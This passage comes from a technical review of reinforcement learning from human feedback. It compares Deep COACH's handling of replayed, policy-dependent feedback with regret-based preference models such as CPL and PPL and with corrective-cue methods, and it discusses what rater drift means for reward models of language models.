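Greedy choice also removes one of COACH's safeguards. A trainer who is too generous by the same amount for every action does no harm on average, but only if the learner sometimes takes the rarer actions, which a greedy learner never does. A greedy dog that prefers the flower bed and gets mild praise for it will choose it every time, and the praise will strengthen the habit. The importance ratio can't correct this because it only reweights actions the learner took.

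The sign of the feedback matters much more in Deep COACH than in the original COACH. The trainer has to punish any behaviour that falls short of the target, or at least any that the agent should move on from, so the feedback is close to a plain label of right or wrong.

A trainer who only praises, like most of the people in Loftin and colleagues' studies, might wait a long time for a greedy agent to do something worth praising. Until the first signal arrives, the buffer is empty and only the entropy bonus changes the policy. The bonus makes the action probabilities more equal but does little to make a better action the most probable one.

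### What happens to old praise

Because feedback depends on the policy, it can also be out of date when it is replayed. A trainer may praise a detour because it is better than what the dog used to do. By the time the algorithm replays that praise, the detour may be the dog's habit, and the same trainer would now praise it much less. The importance ratio corrects for how often the old policy took the detour, but it does not adjust the recorded praise.

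Replaying old feedback does no harm under ideal conditions. The dog at the gate can take the detour, worth 6, or the flower bed, worth 2. When it took the detour one time in ten, its trainer gave +3.6 for the detour and −0.4 for the flower bed. Now it takes the detour nine times in ten, and a trainer who followed the advantage would give +0.4 and −3.6. With a learning rate of 0.05, replaying the old signals with the importance ratio raises the dog's preference for the detour, relative to the flower bed, by a further 0.036 per visit on average, the same amount as fresh signals would.

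The old signals are 3.2 higher than the fresh ones for both actions. The importance ratio makes the replayed actions as frequent, on average, as they would be under the current policy, so this difference, like any amount that is the same for every action, cancels out.

Deep COACH departs from these ideal conditions in several ways:

- The signals are only −1 or +1. Suppose the learner has three actions worth 0, 6 and 10, as in the earlier example. At the early stage, the middle action earns +5.4 and the best earns +9.4, so replaying these signals still favours the best. If the trainer can only press +1 for each, the algorithm can't tell them apart.
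- The agent acts greedily, so the recorded probability is not how often it really took the action, and the ratio corrects for the wrong thing.
- The value of an action can change as the learner improves elsewhere. A detour is worth little to a dog that gets lost halfway, and old punishments for it remain in the buffer after the dog has learned the way.
- The trace applies each signal to earlier decisions too, where a constant amount doesn't cancel.

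The buffer in the Minecraft tests had no size limit, so it never dropped old signals. Suppose a trainer praises a mediocre action ten times when its probability is 0.4, then starts to punish it when its probability has reached 0.6. The importance ratio divides by the probability recorded with each signal, so each old praise counts one and a half times as much as each new punishment. It could take up to 15 punishments to cancel the ten praises. The label counts in Advise have a similar problem. The original COACH avoids it by using each signal only once.

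These problems don't seem to have affected Arumugam and colleagues much, probably because they gave little praise and their tasks needed few intermediate steps. The problems may have contributed to the agent's late lapses in the patrol, but the team didn't test this.

*Policy as Data* (2026) analyses the same trade-off theoretically for a different algorithm, which reuses its own advantage estimates from older policies. A short buffer keeps the data close to the current policy but makes the estimates noisier, while a long one averages over more data but can bias the result towards older policies. That algorithm is designed to learn from an average over past policies, so its old estimates are not simply out of date, as they may be in Deep COACH. Still, the analysis suggests that limiting the buffer would be a simple thing to try in Deep COACH.

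Another option is to interpret the feedback in a way that stays valid as the learner changes. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents EXPAND, a method that takes praise to mean that the action's advantage should be zero. For a learner that always takes the action it values most, an advantage of zero means that no other action is better, so praise marks the action as the best one, whatever the learner does later. The paper argues that this makes its approach a better fit than COACH's for methods that learn from old data. The drawback is that a trainer can no longer praise an action just for being an improvement.

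### Tests by other researchers

Only Sow and Taylor seem to have reported results from a later test of Deep COACH, and Matthew Taylor co-authored the original COACH paper. They compared it with Deep VR-COACH, the deep version of their own algorithm.

In Minecraft, Sow and Taylor repeated the goal-navigation task over ten trials. A program stood in for the trainer and gave feedback by comparing the agent's distance from the block with its distance at the previous step. Deep COACH learned to reach the block consistently, which confirms that it can learn the task without expert trainers. But the program's feedback depended only on the agent's current and previous positions, so it was not policy-dependent.

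The Bowling experiment used ten human trainers and was more demanding. After a few episodes, Deep TAMER scored more than 100 while Deep COACH was still improving slowly. Deep COACH had not caught up after 15 minutes.

The Bowling test favoured Deep TAMER, though. Warnell and colleagues had developed it on this game, and reported that people could train an agent in 15 minutes that often outscored them. Sow and Taylor let Deep TAMER apply each signal to the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds, as Warnell and colleagues had, and ran Deep COACH with the same settings as in Minecraft.

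Those settings are probably a poor fit for Bowling. Warnell and colleagues describe a training session as a few thousand time steps, which over 15 minutes is a fraction of a second per step. If Sow and Taylor's game ran at a similar pace, the three decisions that get nearly all the credit in Deep COACH would cover about a second at most. A trainer who waited to see how many pins fell would be praising whatever the agent did after the throw. A longer trace might have closed much of the gap.

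Other researchers have mostly built on TAMER instead. In *CREW* (2024), a platform for research on people and AI agents working together, 50 people each spent 30 minutes training agents in Bowling and two other games, using a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) compares its method with a version of TAMER. In simulation, a fully trained agent replaced TAMER's human trainer, so the feedback came from a fixed expert rather than someone following the learner's progress.

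*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) leaves COACH out, arguing that the two methods assume such different things about feedback that a fair technical comparison is difficult. Feedback that expresses advantages puts TAMER at a disadvantage, while fixed judgments do the same to COACH. The results so far are consistent with this, since Deep COACH did better with trainers who had helped to design it and worse with the ten trainers on Bowling, but the settings also differed.

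Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also use the name Deep COACH, for an algorithm that learns from corrections. It has better results with people, including average scores of around 900 in a simulated car race with an experienced teacher. Those results are not evidence about the evaluative method, because the teacher tells the agent which way to change its action.

Arumugam and colleagues recommended a larger study in which people with no knowledge of the algorithms would use both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER on several tasks. They wanted it to record the trainers' feedback and satisfaction as well as the agents' scores. Sow and Taylor's Bowling experiment covers only part of this, because it uses one game and reports only scores.

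## Do people also judge relative to the learner when they rate or compare recorded behaviour?

Most training from human judgement no longer involves a person watching live. In the usual form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people pick the better of two recorded clips of behaviour, or of two answers from a language model, and the learner trains on many such choices. A rater may know nothing about how the learner usually behaves, so it isn't obvious that the learner's habits could affect the choice. Several researchers have argued that people do judge clips against a standard. In most of this work the standard is the best possible behaviour, whereas COACH assumes it is the learner's current behaviour.

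### Counting rewards or counting mistakes

Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Researchers call this total the clip's *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead prefer the clip that falls least short of the best available choices. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who built TAMER, both worked on the paper. They call the total shortfall the clip's *regret*:

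$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

V\*, Q\* and A\* are the value, action value and advantage under the best policy. A clip with only optimal actions has a regret of zero, and any mistake raises it. The chance that someone prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}}$$

Suppose a dog is four steps from the door and loses 1 point with every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. The total reward in each clip is −2, so a rater who counted reward would have no preference. But in the first clip the dog has made no mistake, while in the second it ends up six steps from the door and will lose 8 points in all instead of 4. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the formula gives a 98 per cent chance that a rater prefers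 the first.

Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Choices based on partial return also can't rule out a positive reward cycle. If we add 2 points to the reward for every step, the totals of all clips of the same length rise equally, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But the dog now gains a point for each step and does best by never going in. Knox and colleagues prove that regret avoids this problem: if the rater does judge by regret, a method that assumes so will, with enough comparisons, find a reward function with the same best policies as the rater's own.

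Regret also doesn't depend on luck. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal chance, and the alternative always gives 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so a rater who judged by regret would prefer a clip of a lost gamble to a clip of the safe choice. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the rating interface can influence which one they judge.

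### The best policy or the current one

COACH and the regret model both grade an action by its advantage, but they calculate it under different policies. At the garden gate, the flower bed is worth about 2, the detour 6 and the paved path 8. The first two columns of numbers give each route's advantage under the dog's own policy, and the last column gives its advantage under the best policy.

| Route | Dog that takes the flower bed 9 times in 10 | Dog that takes the path 9 times in 10 | Best policy |
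|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | −0.4 | −5.8 | −6 |
| Detour | +3.6 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Paved path | +5.6 | +0.2 | 0 |

Each dog takes the detour the rest of the time. The last two columns are nearly the same because a well-trained dog is already close to the best policy. The two accounts disagree most early in training, when the learner's habits are poor. They also disagree about praise, because no action can have a positive advantage under the best policy, so a rater who graded by regret would never praise anything.

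Like any policy-independent account, the regret model gives all three scripted dogs the same grade for the step left, so it can't explain why people gave the improving dog's step a much higher grade. Adding a constant to make the grades more generous doesn't help.

The regret model could still be right for recorded clips, because comparisons could look independent of the learner even if every rater had the learner's habits in mind. When people choose between two actions from the same state, the baseline cancels out, so they make the same choice whatever the learner usually does. In the table, for example, the detour beats the flower bed by 4 points in every column.

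The baseline matters again if the two clips start in different states, or if people score each clip separately. It can also matter in longer clips, because the value of a clip's final state depends on what the learner would do next. Some kinds of policy dependence don't cancel either. For example, someone who is tired of a joke the learner keeps telling will mark down that joke but not the alternative.

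### What 50 people preferred

Knox and colleagues tested regret against partial return with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to steer a delivery van across a 10 by 10 grid that contained coins and roadblocks. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a small amount that depended on the road surface. The researchers described the points as dollars. Participants practised driving the van, finishing with two runs on the map they would later judge. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

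The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They then checked how well each model predicted choices that it hadn't been fitted to:

| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
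| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a probability. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted people's choices well. Its lead is more convincing because the researchers collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which otherwise learned a policy worse than random moves.

Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people's choices still depended on how much better or worse the van's position became during each clip, with correlations of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends, not just the rewards in between.

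This is only weak evidence that participants compare clips with the best policy. Almost any sensible driver is better off closer to the destination, so an ordinary driver's values would rise and fall much as the best driver's would. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most squares, so participants can't have known the optimal values exactly. They had just driven the van on the same map, and may have judged the clips against what they would have done themselves.

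Participants also saw the pairs in random order, not as the record of one learner, so they did not know any learner's usual behaviour to compare the clips with. The study shows that regret describes choices better than partial return, but it did not test regret against the current-policy advantage.

The regret model, which described people's choices better, also helped with learning. Knox and colleagues divided the comparisons into smaller sets and learned a reward function from each. With about 18 to 90 comparisons per set, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

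### Learning a policy straight from the choices

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a simpler training method, CPL. They assume that the best policy earns a bonus for entropy, as in Deep COACH. In that case the optimal advantage is just a multiple of the logarithm of the best policy's action probability:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

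Here α is the weight of the bonus. CPL can therefore skip the reward function and adjust the policy until the clips that people preferred have the higher total log-probability. If we leave out discounting, each comparison changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\alpha\,(1-P)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t^+,a_t^+) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t^-,a_t^-)\Big]$$

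The plus sign marks the preferred clip, the minus sign marks the other, and P is the probability that the current policy gives to the rater's choice. This is very close to the COACH update, with feedback of 1 − P for every action in the preferred clip and −(1 − P) for every action in the other.

Suppose the rater always says that the detour is better than the flower bed, and α is 1. When the dog takes the detour one time in ten, P is 0.1 and the size of the feedback is 0.9. When it takes the detour nine times in ten, the size of the feedback is 0.1. The update therefore shrinks as the dog improves, even though the rater's judgement stays the same. COACH relies on the trainer to provide these diminishing returns, but CPL's formula produces them, so raters don't need to follow the learner's progress.

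Hejna and colleagues tested CPL mostly on simulated robot arms. The labels came from a program that could already do each task well and that estimated the regret of every clip. CPL learned well from these labels, but this result shows only that the method works if raters judge by regret.

Their test with human choices was much smaller. It used existing comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots, 100 for each of two datasets and 500 for each of the other two. The other methods in the table first learn a reward function.

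| Dataset | CPL | Preference-based IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert data (100) | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Hopper, expert data (100) | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Walker, replay data (500) | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, replay data (500) | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker replay choices don't follow regret because a single person made them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but it would mean that the success of a regret-based method depends on how the rater chooses. Because there were so few human choices, Hejna and colleagues also trained a model to predict them and used it to label many more pairs, so the scores partly depend on how well that model worked.

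### When the clips come from different learners

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, bring the learner's own policy back into the formula. They point out that CPL treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it. Their version grades each action by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where π is the policy that produced the clip. A step towards the door then counts for less if the learner that took it usually gets lost afterwards. The baseline is still the best policy's value, so this is the same as the mixed baseline in the scripted-dog analysis with all the weight on the target.

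This makes the result for the improving dog harder to explain. If its trainers expected it to turn round in the corner and walk through the grass as usual, the formula and the penalties assumed earlier would give the step to the left a grade of −10, compared with −2 for the other dogs.

Cho and colleagues tested their method, PPL, on six simulated robot tasks. Some of the data came from a single policy, and some mixed clips from policies that succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time. PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. The gap was largest when the robot had to pick an object out of a bin. On that task, with mixed data and one comparison per clip, PPL succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time and CPL 18.0 per cent.

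Again, a trained program supplied the labels by estimating regret, so the results don't show how people judge. A human rater would have to guess from a short clip how the learner usually behaves, and might guess badly or not try. Researchers could easily tell raters which learner made each clip, but Cho and colleagues gave this information only to the algorithm.

### Corrections relative to the last action

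Another way to avoid the problem is to ask for a different kind of judgement. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses cues such as "more to the left", which tell the learner how to improve the action it has just taken. This continues Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's work on corrective feedback. A neural network learns to predict the cue for any state and action, and the agent applies the predicted corrections repeatedly until its action stops changing or it reaches a set limit.

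The feedback is relative to a particular action rather than to the learner's usual behaviour. Someone who wants the robot to steer left of a given angle should give the same cue however the robot has steered before, so the feedback is policy-independent in the terms used for live training. CueLearner relies on this when it adapts an existing policy, because it retrains the network on old cues together with cues for the corrected actions. A trainer who at first accepted a rough improvement and later became stricter would give it contradictory examples.

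In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues cut the number of training steps by about a third. Matching the cues took about five times as many ratings of good or bad in that game, and almost ten times as many in a navigation task with a four-legged robot. But programs gave the feedback in these comparisons, and Schiavi and colleagues used a person only for a final test on a real robot. They have good evidence that a cue carries more information than a rating, but they didn't test whether people give cues consistently as the learner improves.

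### Raters whose standards move

*Pref-GUIDE* addresses raters' changing standards. It assumes that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to pursue the goal, so the same behaviour may get a good rating at first and a bad one afterwards. The 50 people in its data rated agents live, and the method uses the recorded ratings to continue training after the raters have left.

The method turns ratings into comparisons, but only between moments close together. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, giving 45 comparisons per window. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records no preference. If a rater's baseline stays roughly constant over the five seconds, it cancels out in each comparison. However, the baseline may differ between the states the agent passes through in that time.

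With ratings from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way did better in all three games than those trained by GUIDE, an earlier method that predicts the ratings themselves. With ratings from all 50 people, the new method did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game. A version that combined the outputs of models trained on different raters did best overall.

Performance also dropped when the researchers removed the five-second limit and compared ratings from any time. This is indirect evidence that standards drift over a session, although fatigue or distraction could have the same effect. A rising standard should specifically make later ratings of the same behaviour lower than earlier ones, but the researchers didn't test for this.

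Raters may also be wrong about how much the learner has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct an agent's moves in a grid over five rounds. After each round, the system proposed the pre-trained policy that best matched the corrections so far. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse. They judged the updates more accurately after seeing the old and new policies side by side on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

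This could matter for any judgement relative to the learner. People who overestimate the agent's progress will grade it too harshly, which may have happened with the steady dog. However, Solomon and colleagues measured opinions of the agent, not grades for its actions.

It is also unsettled how fast a learner can safely adapt when the standard it is judged by changes. Bahrpeyma reviews twelve families of methods for adjusting reward during training, counting live human feedback and learned preferences as separate families, and treats the link between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning as an open problem.

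For language models, the effect of judging relative to the learner depends on whether raters compare answers or score them one at a time. Hejna and colleagues show that Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices, is a special case of CPL in which each clip is a single action from the same starting state. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so a rater's general standard cancels out. It doesn't cancel when the rater scores a single answer. Suppose an early model usually writes answers worth 2.4, and a rater who scores relative to that level gives +3.6 to one worth 6. Later the model usually writes answers worth 7.8, and the same rater gives +0.2 to one worth 8. A reward model trained on both scores would learn to prefer the worse answer.

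The experiments on vans, robots and games can't show how much people judge language models this way, because no participants rated a language model. The risk is greatest when developers combine scores from successive versions of a model. They could reduce it by having the same person compare old and new answers to the same prompt.
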